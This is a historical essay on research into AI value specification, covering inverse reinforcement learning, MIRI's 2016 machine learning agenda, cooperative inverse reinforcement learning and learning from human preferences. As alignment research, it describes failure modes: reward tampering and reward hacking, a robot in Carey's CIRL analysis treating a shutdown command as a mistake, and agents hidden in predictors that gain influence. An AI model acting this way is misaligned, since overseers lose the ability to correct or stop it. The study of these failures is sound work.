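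The result holds even if the observer knows the person's entire policy and the environment, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a lack of data. Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change how outcomes are ranked, and observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can rule out many rewards. Neither fact resolves the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the person's planner.

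Another assumption is that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that short programs can do things like reverse a reward or pick the highest-scoring action. One could invent a language in which the correct pair has the description "0" and every other pair has an extremely long description, but its designer would already need to know which pair was correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this with evidence about how detailed human irrationality is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, across cultures and within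 them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. If the conjecture is wrong, Occam's razor may not favour the absurd pairs, but it still doesn't distinguish the correct pair from its mirror image.

### Ways around the result

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that value learning is impossible. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions* and hoped that a few would be enough for a system to infer the rest from data.

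The way a person arrives at a decision is one source of extra information. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She stays in the game. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to let Bob win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action fits both explanations, but if she were a program, an observer could read which calculation she made. The observer would still have to know that the variable called "cards" stands for cards, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

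Armstrong argued in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that having several theories that fit the data equally well is a problem for inferring values, though not for physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions for ever, it doesn't matter which one people use. Two accounts of what a person wants can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on one will do the opposite of a machine that acts on the other. This seems right, and it explains why people who only want to predict behaviour don't notice the problem. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong noted that predicting behaviour and inferring values often feel like the same task, because people seem to predict others better when they assume those others want specific things.

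He later restated the argument more simply. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* adds that a system that already understood human concepts might need very little extra information, because people could point it to existing material. No system in 2017 understood human concepts well enough for this. Today's language models come much closer, though someone still has to choose which material a system should rely on.

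In the discussion of Shah's essay, one reader proposed that a system learn human values in two stages. It would first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, with safety, support and no manipulation. It would then learn their values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this treats everything people do as a possible mistake except what they say about how they want to live. He thought this was a better model of error than most, but still an assumption. The reader agreed that he might be wrong about how he wanted to live.

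A more radical response is that people have no fixed reward to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that experience and social life keep reshaping preferences, and that acting rationally is itself a learned norm. Preference-based theories have to assume both that people maximise something and what they maximise in each context. The paper uses Occam's razor to reject such theories in favour of one with fewer assumptions. If it is right, the reward that inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer doesn't exist, which is close to the outcome Christiano thought most likely.

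### Recent theory

Russell was still working on the problem in 2026. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying various kinds of film. An observer sees only their choices and has to infer the reward from them.

They first assumed only that the person learns well, in the sense that the average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero. Under this assumption, the observer can discover only the person's favourite option. Someone who always takes the first option might love it and be indifferent to the rest, or might like every option equally, and the observer has no way to tell which. Whatever method the observer uses, its total error will in some cases grow in proportion to the number of choices.

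The result is better if the person converges on the logistic rule. The observer counts how often the person picks each option and calculates the rewards from the frequencies, and the average error shrinks to zero. This is possible because the person makes mistakes. Someone who never did would show only which option they liked best. For cake and salad, the formula gives a difference of ln(7/3)/*β*, the same as in the table above, so the observer must know *β* in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledged that the logistic rule doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because a person would have to estimate every reward perfectly to follow it exactly.

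Other results reduce how much the observer needs to know. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof from 2022 that if someone acts in environments that differ in the right way, the inferred reward will also work in new ones, even when the observer can't identify it completely. Researchers have continued to build on the definition from 2000. They can now say exactly what an observer can learn under a given assumption about human error, but they can't tell from the theory which assumption is true.

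### What people would want if they knew more

Even a perfect model of what a person wants now would not settle what to do when people don't know what they ought to want, a problem called normative uncertainty. Soares thought that a system that extracts preferences from its operators might be enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but might not be for a goal such as "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think".

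One approach is to extrapolate the operators' judgement, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 for humanity as a whole. According to Soares, in 2014 Christiano informally proposed a way to do this safely. Soares also raised the ethical concern that a system working out what people would decide might simulate their thinking in enough detail that the simulation might be conscious.

MIRI also did a little formal work in this area. In 2014, Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon wrote a short technical note on agents that don't know which of several utility functions is the true one. Soares compared this problem to combining votes. It is difficult even when the probabilities are known because utility functions, like voters' preferences, have no common scale. Multiplying one utility function by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but it makes that function outweigh the others in Dewey's formula.

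Decision theorists have taken up the question more recently. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) notes that standard decision theories allow for uncertainty about facts but assume fixed values, and it extends the theory to remove that assumption.

### Whether anyone had a solution in principle

In February 2017, Yudkowsky wrote in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule "even in principle". The rule would be a program that takes observations of people, or a full description of the physical world, and returns either the people's true values or a limited task they want done. His example of a limited task was to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make one strawberry, and stop, with as few side effects as possible.

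His reasons overlap with Armstrong's. If a system's goal depends on a signal from people, it has an incentive to tamper with the signal to make the goal easier to achieve. People also make mistakes, especially about complicated questions, and may not notice that a plan has gone wrong until it is too late to press a button. If the system learned the rule itself, people would still need a reliable signal for when it had learned the right one. They would also have trouble telling whether a rule that worked in development would keep working afterward. For example, the rule "something good just happened if the humans smiled" might do well on a small scale.

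Yudkowsky set a strict standard by asking for realistic pseudocode. By a looser standard, there were several formulations. Dewey had defined the agent, Ng and Russell had defined the inference, and Armstrong had defined what it means for an agent not to manipulate its own learning. Shah later counted extrapolation among the attempts to define what people would want a system to do, given unlimited computing power. But each formulation left the hardest part unspecified. Dewey's agent requires probabilities for utility functions, Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning requires a model of human error, and Armstrong's replaceable agent requires the correct new goal.

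Christiano, Armstrong and Mindermann worked on the problem separately from MIRI's core staff, though Armstrong and Christiano had ties to the institute and MIRI helped fund the 2017 paper. They stopped at the same obstacle, and Russell's group still had to assume it away in 2026. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem itself held researchers back.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is weaker evidence about what happened inside MIRI. They published it in December 2017, so it can't have discouraged anyone in 2014. Earlier work also shows that a researcher who shared MIRI's preference for proofs could find problems to work on. Armstrong proved theorems about manipulation in 2015, and his and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards uses short proofs that someone could have written years earlier. MIRI's full-time researchers produced little work of this kind.

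Yudkowsky didn't think the rule had to be complicated. Human values contain a great deal of detail, but that detail is in people's brains, and a short program might be able to extract it. For limited tasks, he saw "no strong reason" to expect a complex rule. His statement is therefore good evidence that nobody had found a rule by 2017, but it gives little reason to think that a few more people would have failed to find one.

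## What happened when MIRI raised the priority in 2016

MIRI raised the priority of value specification in 2016, when it started the machine learning agenda. In MIRI's strategy update that August, Soares wrote that the agenda was mainly about error tolerance and value specification, which made both "much higher priorities for us this year". MIRI still made slightly less progress on value specification in 2016 than he had forecast, and in 2017 it mostly stopped working on the agenda. This suggests that low priority was not the main reason MIRI made little progress on the problem.

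### What changed

MIRI (2016) announced the agenda in May, in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus*. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. By August, Soares was also counting on work from Armstrong and from Ryan Carey, a data scientist who joined in a junior post in September. Yudkowsky and Soares planned to split their time between these problems and writing explanations of MIRI's views.

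The 2014 agenda made no assumption about what advanced AI would look like. The new agenda started from the possibility that techniques similar to current machine learning would produce it. Recent progress in deep learning had made this more plausible. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides for a workshop in August, added the assumption that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon.

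MIRI also set itself an easier target. Taylor and her colleagues concentrated on systems that carry out limited tasks on instruction and stop when the result is good enough, rather than on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a "sovereign", an AI that tries to improve the whole world over the long term. People would still have to specify the task and rule out harmful ways of doing it.

One of Soares's several reasons for the agenda was its potential to "encourage more alignment work by the ML community." He was trying to recruit machine learning researchers to work on the problem with MIRI, not leave it to them. In the same update, he wrote that without MIRI, the most long-term and poorly understood parts of alignment would be almost entirely neglected.

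MIRI also hoped that work on the agenda would show how tractable early safety research on machine learning systems was.

### The eight topics

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set a demanding standard in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after some period of learning.

The first topic, inductive ambiguity identification, continues the 2014 problem of noticing what the training examples leave undecided. In this agenda's version of the tank parable, a network had seen Soviet tanks only in sunshine and American ones only under cloud. A better system would notice the gap and ask. Taylor and colleagues considered several existing methods and found problems with each:

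- A Bayesian classifier keeps track of its own uncertainty. If one of its variables is how much the light matters, it will be unsure about a tank in unfamiliar light, but someone has to include the right variables.
- An active learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the labels and asks about cases on which they disagree. The known guarantees mostly require very simple hypotheses, or new examples that resemble the old ones. An enemy who found out about the system could break the second condition by disguising its tanks.
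- A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, say. This isn't enough if a single mistake could be disastrous.

Another topic, generalizable environmental goals, is close to ontology identification. Taylor and colleagues wanted a way to give a system a goal such as having an actual strawberry in the room, even when the system could make its sensors show one that wasn't there.

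The problem of conservative concepts is how a system should interpret a goal it has learned from examples. A system given detailed information about 100 burritos should make more burritos like them, but by default it might make extremely small ones, which are cheaper and arguably still burritos. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that introduced the agenda, compares this problem with ambiguity identification by imagining a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers the cat as an ingredient. A robot that identifies ambiguities asks whether cats are food, while a conservative robot assumes they aren't, since leaving out some foods is safer than including things that aren't food. MIRI did not know how to formalise the conservative robot's reasoning.

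Two more topics rely on people's judgement instead of a stated goal. One is how to build a system that imitates a person doing a complicated task. A common method trains a second system to tell the imitation from the original, but then the imitator only has to match the person in ways the second system can detect. The other is informed oversight, in which a system gives its overseer the information they need to judge its work. For example, someone training a system to write original stories needs to know whether it has plagiarised them, but this may be hard to tell from the stories alone.

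The last three topics are ways to limit the damage from a badly specified goal. Impact measures should let a system improve a homeless family's life by building them a house, but stop it from demolishing the neighbours' houses for materials. Mild optimisation means getting a system to pursue its goal without trying too hard. Averting instrumental incentives means removing a system's reasons to seek resources or prevent its own shutdown.

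### How MIRI classified the agenda

Taylor and colleagues wrote that some of the eight topics were about value specification, some about error tolerance and some about both. They added that the two could be hard to tell apart, because people value not having their mistakes turn into catastrophes.

MIRI's post about the agenda has a chart that matches its topics with those of the 2014 agenda and of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research proposal led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah at Google Brain. The chart has only two headings, high reliability and error tolerance. Environmental goals come under high reliability, beside ontology identification. The other seven topics come under error tolerance, including ambiguity identification, which the 2014 agenda counted as value specification. Two of the 2014 value specification problems, operator modelling and normative uncertainty, do not appear.

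*Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a MIRI research overview from October 2017 or later, makes the same choice and labels the machine learning agenda "Error tolerance focus". Its joint section on error tolerance and value learning has two papers, Soares's on value learning and one on corrigibility, and both predate the 2016 agenda.

In 2017, MIRI still described most research on the agenda as either error tolerance or value specification. But under the agenda, MIRI allotted about half of its research time to a mixture of topics, and only part of that half was for specifying goals.

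### Learners that correct their own bias

MIRI's review of 2016 gives two examples of the year's work on value specification. One is a series of forum posts by Taylor and Carey on online learning, in which a system repeatedly makes a prediction and adjusts based on how good it was. MIRI (2016) listed the first post as new in its November newsletter, six months after announcing the agenda.

That post, *Online Learning 1*, describes Taylor's idea for a learner with several advisers. Each adviser corrects the learner's prediction, for example by indicating that it is always too low, instead of making its own prediction as in the usual set-up. The learner weights each adviser by how much it trusts it, then looks for a prediction that the weighted average of the corrections would leave unchanged. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that one exists if predictions are limited to a bounded range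 and the corrections vary smoothly enough.

Suppose the learner has to predict the probability *p* that people will approve of a plan. One adviser always moves the prediction halfway towards 1, to (1 + *p*)/2, and the other always halves it, to *p*/2. If the first adviser has weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the average correction is

*w*(1 + *p*)/2 + (1 − *w*)*p*/2 = *w*/2 + *p*/2.

This equals *p* only when *p* = *w*, so the learner predicts *w*. If people then approve more often than the learner predicted, the first adviser's corrections would have helped. The learner gives that adviser more weight and makes a higher prediction next time.

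The result concerns regret, which measures how much better the learner would have done by taking one adviser's correction every time. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the prediction in round *t*, ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> the penalty for a prediction in that round, and *f<sub>k</sub>* the correction made by adviser *k*, the regret after *T* rounds is

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [ℓ<sub>*t*</sub>(*p<sub>t</sub>*) − ℓ<sub>*t*</sub>(*f<sub>k</sub>*(*p<sub>t</sub>*))].

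With a standard method of adjusting the weights, total regret grows only in proportion to √*T* over *T* rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. The learner therefore can't keep making a systematic mistake that it would avoid by following one of its advisers.

The post acknowledges that finding the unchanged prediction may take far too much computation. A commenter pointed out that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour had introduced a very similar idea in 2007 for linear corrections, where the unchanged prediction is easy to find.

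The second post, *Online Learning 2*, is about avoiding rare catastrophes. A learner tries out several strategies where mistakes do no harm, for example in a simulation, and then has to choose one to use in the real world. Each strategy's score combines its reward with a penalty for its risk of catastrophe. If people accept very little risk, the penalty is enormous, and ordinary methods need an impractical number of trials because dangerous situations rarely come up.

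Taylor's solution is to test strategies mostly on situations that are likely to be dangerous. The learner needs a guess about which situations those are, and the guess must not underestimate the probability of a truly dangerous one by more than a known factor *a*. The number of trials then depends on *a* instead of on how small the accepted risk is. The post lists several obstacles. A guess that is good enough for every strategy may be very difficult to find, and a system that escapes from its simulation can do real harm while it is still learning. *Online Learning 3* calls this model oversimplified because it assumes a fixed distribution of situations and a clean division between learning and use.

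Researchers outside MIRI later worked on a similar problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that can't safely try everything but can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. It tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because small risks add up. A 99.9% chance of surviving each round leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

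MIRI counted the online learning posts as value specification, but the posts start from a goal that is already specified. The first learner gets the penalty for each prediction as input, and the second observes rewards and risks. A programmer who wanted to use either learner for human values would still have to decide where those numbers come from.

### Predicting people who consult one another

The other example in MIRI's review is Taylor's analysis of how errors might spread in a system of people consulting one another. This probably refers to her post *Predicting HCH using expert advice*. HCH is Christiano's idea of a person who answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If an AI system could predict such a group's answer, people could use it to get carefully considered answers without writing down what makes an answer good.

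Taylor first considered a single person. The system has *K* candidate models of how the person answers questions, and she assumed that one of them is right. When the models disagree too much, the system flags the question as ambiguous and asks the person, which is a form of ambiguity identification. A known result limits the number of questions it has to ask to roughly *K*/ε² to get within a small error ε of the right model's predictions.

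But good predictions of single answers can combine into a bad prediction of several answers together. Suppose the system's data show that a person will answer 0 to one of two questions and 1 to the other, but not which answer goes with which question. The two answers must sum to 1. If the system predicts each answer separately, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability both times. The predicted sum is then 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5, and 2 with probability 0.25, so it is wrong half the time. With ten such pairs of questions, the system would get all ten sums right only about once in a thousand attempts.

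The system could test its models on several questions at once, but this becomes resource-intensive and doesn't help much with large groups, where connections among many answers matter. A bad model could also get those connections wrong in ways that short tests would rarely reveal. Taylor wrote that she had "basically given up" on predicting large groups with untrusted models.

She thought something similar could still be useful. Each predicted answer could count as coming from a slightly different version of the person. If the system can't predict Bob's favourite colour, two versions of Bob may name different colours, but they could probably still work together. Taking the majority answer from several versions would help stop a local error from spreading through the group.

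She later doubted the first step too. It assumes that the right model makes the best possible use of its evidence, which no model with limited computing power can do. A malicious model could concentrate its computing power on certain questions and answer those extremely well. If the system used those questions to choose between models, it would discard the honest ones.

Taylor took a vague idea about consulting people, stated part of it mathematically, and found out where it failed. MIRI valued this kind of progress in its research on reliable agents, but Taylor's work did not lead to a working method.

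### Why so little came of it

In its review of 2016, MIRI said it fell short in error tolerance and value specification because the investigations were still very preliminary and researchers had spent much of the middle and end of the year writing up results and proposals. Soares considered the time spent on writing one of MIRI's main mistakes of the year.

The writing probably hurt the new agenda more than the old one. By the summer, MIRI already had its main result on logical uncertainty and was preparing to announce it. The new agenda depended more on the end of the year, when Soares expected "a few months of uninterrupted research time". Taylor spent part of that time on the logical induction paper.

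In her 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, she gave a different main reason, which was that the problems were very difficult. With Carey's help she had developed some concrete ideas about ambiguity identification. In retrospect these seemed to her like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of this. On many of the other topics, she and her colleagues had reached only a slightly better but still vague understanding.

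Taylor traced the difficulty partly to how the researchers had chosen the problems. For logical uncertainty, they had a strong intuition that some method would work given unlimited time. For the new topics, they had a method with a known flaw and a vague reason to think a better one existed, such as the fact that people somehow manage the task. This combination turned out to be a poor guide to which problems they could make progress on.

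It was also unclear what would count as a solution. Taylor preferred theory to experiments, and she had a better sense of what a good mathematical answer would look like for the agent foundations problems. She wasn't sure that the problem of environmental goals even had a recognisable mathematical statement, and she found it hard to say what a proof that some method would work would assume or conclude. She had come to think that this and some other AI safety problems were philosophically hard, so people would have to change how they thought about them before they could choose the right thing to formalise.

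Taylor's account is the most direct evidence from inside MIRI that the lack of a formulation held the work back. MIRI's work on reliable agents could leave complicated goals aside and use a simple example, such as a machine that makes diamond. The 2016 agenda was meant to address the whole alignment problem, assuming that people already had powerful learning systems, so Taylor and her colleagues ran into the difficulty of specifying goals almost at once.

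However, her preference for theory limits what the account can show about the problem. She acknowledged this preference as a personal bias and wrote that the topics had turned out not to suit a purely theoretical approach. Researchers who ran more experiments might have made more progress. MIRI had begun to prepare for some experiments, and Carey was setting up software for a machine learning project with LaVictoire, but neither of MIRI's two examples of work on value specification was an experiment.

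### How the effort ended

By March 2017, eight months after MIRI published the agenda, Soares expected only limited public progress on value specification that year. According to MIRI's strategy update, senior staff had come to think that advanced AI would probably arrive sooner, which made them more inclined to think it would resemble current machine learning. Although this should have made the 2016 agenda more attractive, MIRI planned to start new exploratory research and keep it private at least until late in the year.

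By then Taylor was working on another question with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, a new researcher. They were studying methods that, like AIXI, make predictions by testing a huge number of programs. One of those programs might contain an agent with its own goals, which could predict well for a while in order to gain influence. This work was closest to MIRI's research on reliable agents.

MIRI described the end of the effort in its review of 2017. It still considered the machine learning problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. The researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects on good terms. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than planned, so at least some of them had evidently left the payroll.

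When MIRI moved value learning into its new category of robust delegation, it also created a category called subsystem alignment, which covers the question about agents inside prediction methods. MIRI credited three pieces of writing with starting its work on that question, including one by Taylor, who led the 2016 agenda. So she contributed to MIRI's later research, but mainly on a problem that wasn't on her list.

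A little work on values continued under robust delegation. Kosoy developed a framework for a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, and Carey described how one proposal for learning people's preferences could fail to make a system corrigible. MIRI also credited Demski with identifying "stable pointers to value" as a central requirement for giving a system values. A pointer refers to what people value without fully describing it. It has to be stable because the system's model of the world will change and the system may be able to tamper with whatever the pointer refers to.

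Demski's requirement is close to the topic of environmental goals, where people want a system to pursue a real strawberry whatever its sensors show. It gave researchers a name for what a solution should achieve, which Taylor had found missing, but the name was still far from a formal definition.

### Whether it was a fair test

The researchers did much less work on the agenda than MIRI had announced. Taylor, who was officially the agenda's leader, wrote that she "mostly did other things" and admitted that this made the official story "somewhat misleading". In September 2016 she worked on the logical induction paper. She spent November and December on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, the start of 2017 on prediction methods, and the time until April on strategy and on how groups form beliefs. October is the only month in that period without some other main activity. Her statement dates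 everything after December to 2016, which must be a mistake.

Critch also worked on other things. He gave talks on logical induction at Princeton, Harvard and MIT in 2016, and he worked out a way for people who disagree about policies to compromise, which MIRI counted as decision theory. So although half of the research team was assigned to the agenda, it took up far less than half of the team's time.

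The test was also short. Vingean reflection had no major advance between late 2012 and logical induction in 2016, and it would have looked as hopeless as value specification if MIRI had judged it by any single year in between. Research on values might have needed a similar idea from another field, and nobody could have planned for one to arrive in the first year.

These weaknesses would make the result almost worthless if the researchers had been called away for unrelated reasons. The logical induction paper was partly such a reason, because MIRI had to write it whatever happened to the new agenda. But Taylor wrote that she repeatedly found other things that felt better to work on, perhaps because the agenda's problems were so hard. She also expected those other things to be worth more. If the difficulty put her off, it partly caused the lack of time, and a stricter schedule might only have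 kept her longer on problems she couldn't solve.

Low priority may still be part of the explanation, because MIRI never found out what several people could do about value specification in a few years of steady work. But announcing a higher priority was not enough to get even one year of such work from the person most committed to the agenda. Taylor's statement gives no sign that results were accumulating when she stopped, so it doesn't support the idea that the turn to machine learning simply ended too early.

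## Whether machine learning researchers took the problem up

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at universities and AI companies took up several parts of value specification, and one of their methods became a standard way to train language models. Their work can explain MIRI's lack of progress only if MIRI expected it and left the problem to them.

### What MIRI expected

MIRI's staff don't seem to have said publicly that other people would solve value learning, and their "uncrowded" filter is only weak evidence that they expected this. They used the filter to avoid problems that ordinary AI research would probably solve, but Soares and Fallenstein applied it to the whole agenda and still included value learning.

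In August 2015, Soares answered donors who wondered what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't. He explained in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* (MIRI, 2015), published during a fundraiser, that MIRI had chosen the agenda's problems partly because they didn't seem to be "on the default path". He described the safety work in industry as making neural networks more transparent, better calibrated and less prone to error. When he told people in industry about the problems on MIRI's agenda, they usually replied that they weren't working on those and would like to hear about any answers.

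He thought academics would be more useful later. They often extend an existing formal theory and look for practical approximations, but they rarely create a theory for a problem that nobody can solve even in principle. Soares had similarly said in June that many more people might work on the theory of reliable agents once MIRI had formalised it. By the same reasoning, MIRI should have expected others to neglect most of value learning, since hardly any of it had been formalised.

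The closest thing to a direct statement is a note in MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraising post. Soares wanted the first generally intelligent systems to be "alignable", meaning that people could align them at all. He saw making such a system "sufficiently aligned" as a further task, perhaps just as hard and important, and expected the wider research community to be better suited to it. He didn't mention value learning in the note, but elsewhere in the post he described value specification as finding better approximations of people's values, which sounds more like the further task. He wrote this almost two years after the agenda, so it is weak evidence about MIRI's reasons in 2014.

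At its question session that October, MIRI (2016) still summed up its strategy as doing research "that we think others won't do". When someone asked why, in that case, it was moving into machine learning, Taylor answered that the topics on her agenda were quite neglected. She accepted that others might study some of them anyway, perhaps much later. But she thought it mattered more that there would be less safety research in total if advanced AI came soon, and that good early work would give other researchers something to build on.

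Another participant asked how anyone would choose the right goal for an AI that could reliably keep one. MIRI answered that this was difficult, but that its biggest concern was that people might learn to build misaligned systems well before they could build aligned ones. That concern is a reason to postpone value specification even if nobody else ever works on it.

### The grants of 2015

Work on values outside MIRI grew soon after MIRI published its agenda. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research grants (Soares, writing as So8res, 2015, *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!*). In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which ran the grant programme, announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. Besides the grants to MIRI and Sotala, at least five were for research on human values or human judgement.

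| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral metareasoning | $343,000 |
| Francesca Rossi, University of Padua | Ethical principles in collective decisions | $275,000 |
| Owain Evans, University of Oxford | Inferring human values | $227,000 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke University | Building ethics into AI | $200,000 |
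| Paul Christiano, University of California, Berkeley | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 |

Together these come to about $1.1 million, compared with the $1.65 million MIRI spent in total in 2015. Russell's and Evans's projects were the closest to MIRI's problem. Russell wanted to give machines something like people's ordinary ability to work out what others want, while allowing for human limits. For example, people haven't cured cancer, but that doesn't mean they don't care about curing it. Evans wanted to infer people's preferences without assuming that they always act on them optimally.

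In the discussion under the fundraising post, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, observed that the grants had put several teams to work on learning human values. He thought none of them was asking what would happen if a very powerful system learned those values slightly wrong, and he suggested that MIRI start a team to study this. Soares was considering a second team, which might pursue Christiano's idea of reducing alignment to predicting human behaviour. But MIRI planned to start that team only if the fundraiser reached $6 million, and it raised about $632,000.

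In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, eleven times what MIRI received from the same funder that year. Dewey noted in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) that the center's researchers had published on both value specification and error tolerance and were still working on both.

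MIRI welcomed the work of Russell and his students on value learning, listing it in its August 2016 strategy update among the signs that alignment was becoming mainstream. MIRI doesn't appear to have been leaving the problem to others, since it raised the priority of value specification in the same update and didn't give other groups' work as its reason when it cut back in 2017.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

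*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the problem as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward but only the person knows what it is. This keeps the robot from copying the person's reward too literally and pursuing the wrong goal. If it watches someone who wants coffee every morning, for example, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

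In the game, a number or list of numbers θ describes what the person wants. The person sees θ at the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both then act, and both receive

*R*(*s*, *a*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>R</sub>; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*<sub>H</sub> the person's action and *a*<sub>R</sub> the robot's. The robot does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to find out what θ is, and the person has a reason to teach it.

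One result is that the person should sometimes do something that would be a mistake if they were alone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

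Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more. Someone working alone would make two staples. If the robot assumes that people act this way, it concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. The total is

92 × 0.51 = 46.92.

The person could instead make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less to them. If the robot takes this to mean that the two products are about equally valuable, it makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples is better only when 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so θ must be below 41/92, or about 0.45. Similarly, making two paperclips is better only when θ is above about 0.55.

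Earlier value learning methods treated the person as an expert who acts as well as possible and ignores the observer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail even when the person is perfectly rational. They also showed that the best joint strategy can be found by solving a standard problem with a single decision-maker, which made the game easier to analyse. Both results are proofs about a simplified model, which is the kind of progress MIRI looked for in its own research.

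The game still leaves part of value specification to the programmers, who have to supply the possible values of θ, the robot's initial probabilities and the formula that turns θ into a reward. Dewey's 2011 value learner had a similar gap.

Ryan Carey, who had worked on MIRI's machine learning agenda, objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the gap could be dangerous. MIRI listed the paper among its notable work of the year. Russell's group had argued that a robot uncertain about its reward would let a person switch it off, because it could learn something about what is valuable from the person's decision. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting straight away has an expected value of 2. If the robot lets a well-informed person stop the action when it would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6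 × 10 = 6, so the robot prefers to let the person decide.

Now suppose the programmers forgot whatever makes the action harmful, so that every reward the robot considers possible gives the action a value between 2 and 10. When the person presses the switch, the robot has to treat the command as a mistake, because its model includes no case where stopping is right. It has no incentive to obey, so the command fails when the programmers have made an error, which is one of the cases where people most need it to work.

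Carey wanted systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, carefully checked part works correctly, rather than that the whole set of possible rewards is correct. He did not conclude that value learning was useless, and he described difficulties with simple ways of building such systems.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for machine learning researchers, and they wanted problems that people could study with the systems of the time. They illustrated their five topics with a cleaning robot:

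- Side effects: it shouldn't knock over a vase because going through it is faster.
- Reward hacking: if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it shouldn't cover the mess or switch off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone, although people can't check every object it picks up.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
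- Changed conditions: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these is about how to find out what people value in general. For side effects and reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues considered a designer who has a goal in mind but writes it down badly. For oversight, they considered a designer who can evaluate the result correctly but lacks the resources to do so often. One of their suggestions was to train a learner that sees its reward only on a small fraction of occasions and has to estimate it the rest of the time. They proposed starting with simple control tasks and moving on to Atari games.

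Estimating a missing reward is a small version of value learning, and much easier than the problem in MIRI's agenda. Researchers could measure whether an estimate worked by comparing it with the true score, whereas MIRI had trouble saying what would count as success in value specification.

When MIRI announced its machine learning agenda, it acknowledged four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*. It credited Christiano, along with Yudkowsky, with many of the initial ideas and thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussions. It would therefore be misleading to describe the six as a separate community that happened to find MIRI's problem.

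### Learning from comparisons

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested a way to teach a system a goal that nobody had written down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, they showed a person two video clips of a system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Three processes ran together:

1. The system acts in its environment and learns to earn as much *predicted* reward as it can.
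2. A person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour.
3. A neural network adjusts its predictions of reward to fit the person's answers.

If *r*(σ) is the total predicted reward in clip σ, the network assumes that the person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ with probability

e<sup>*r*(σ₁)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(σ₁)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(σ₂)</sup>).

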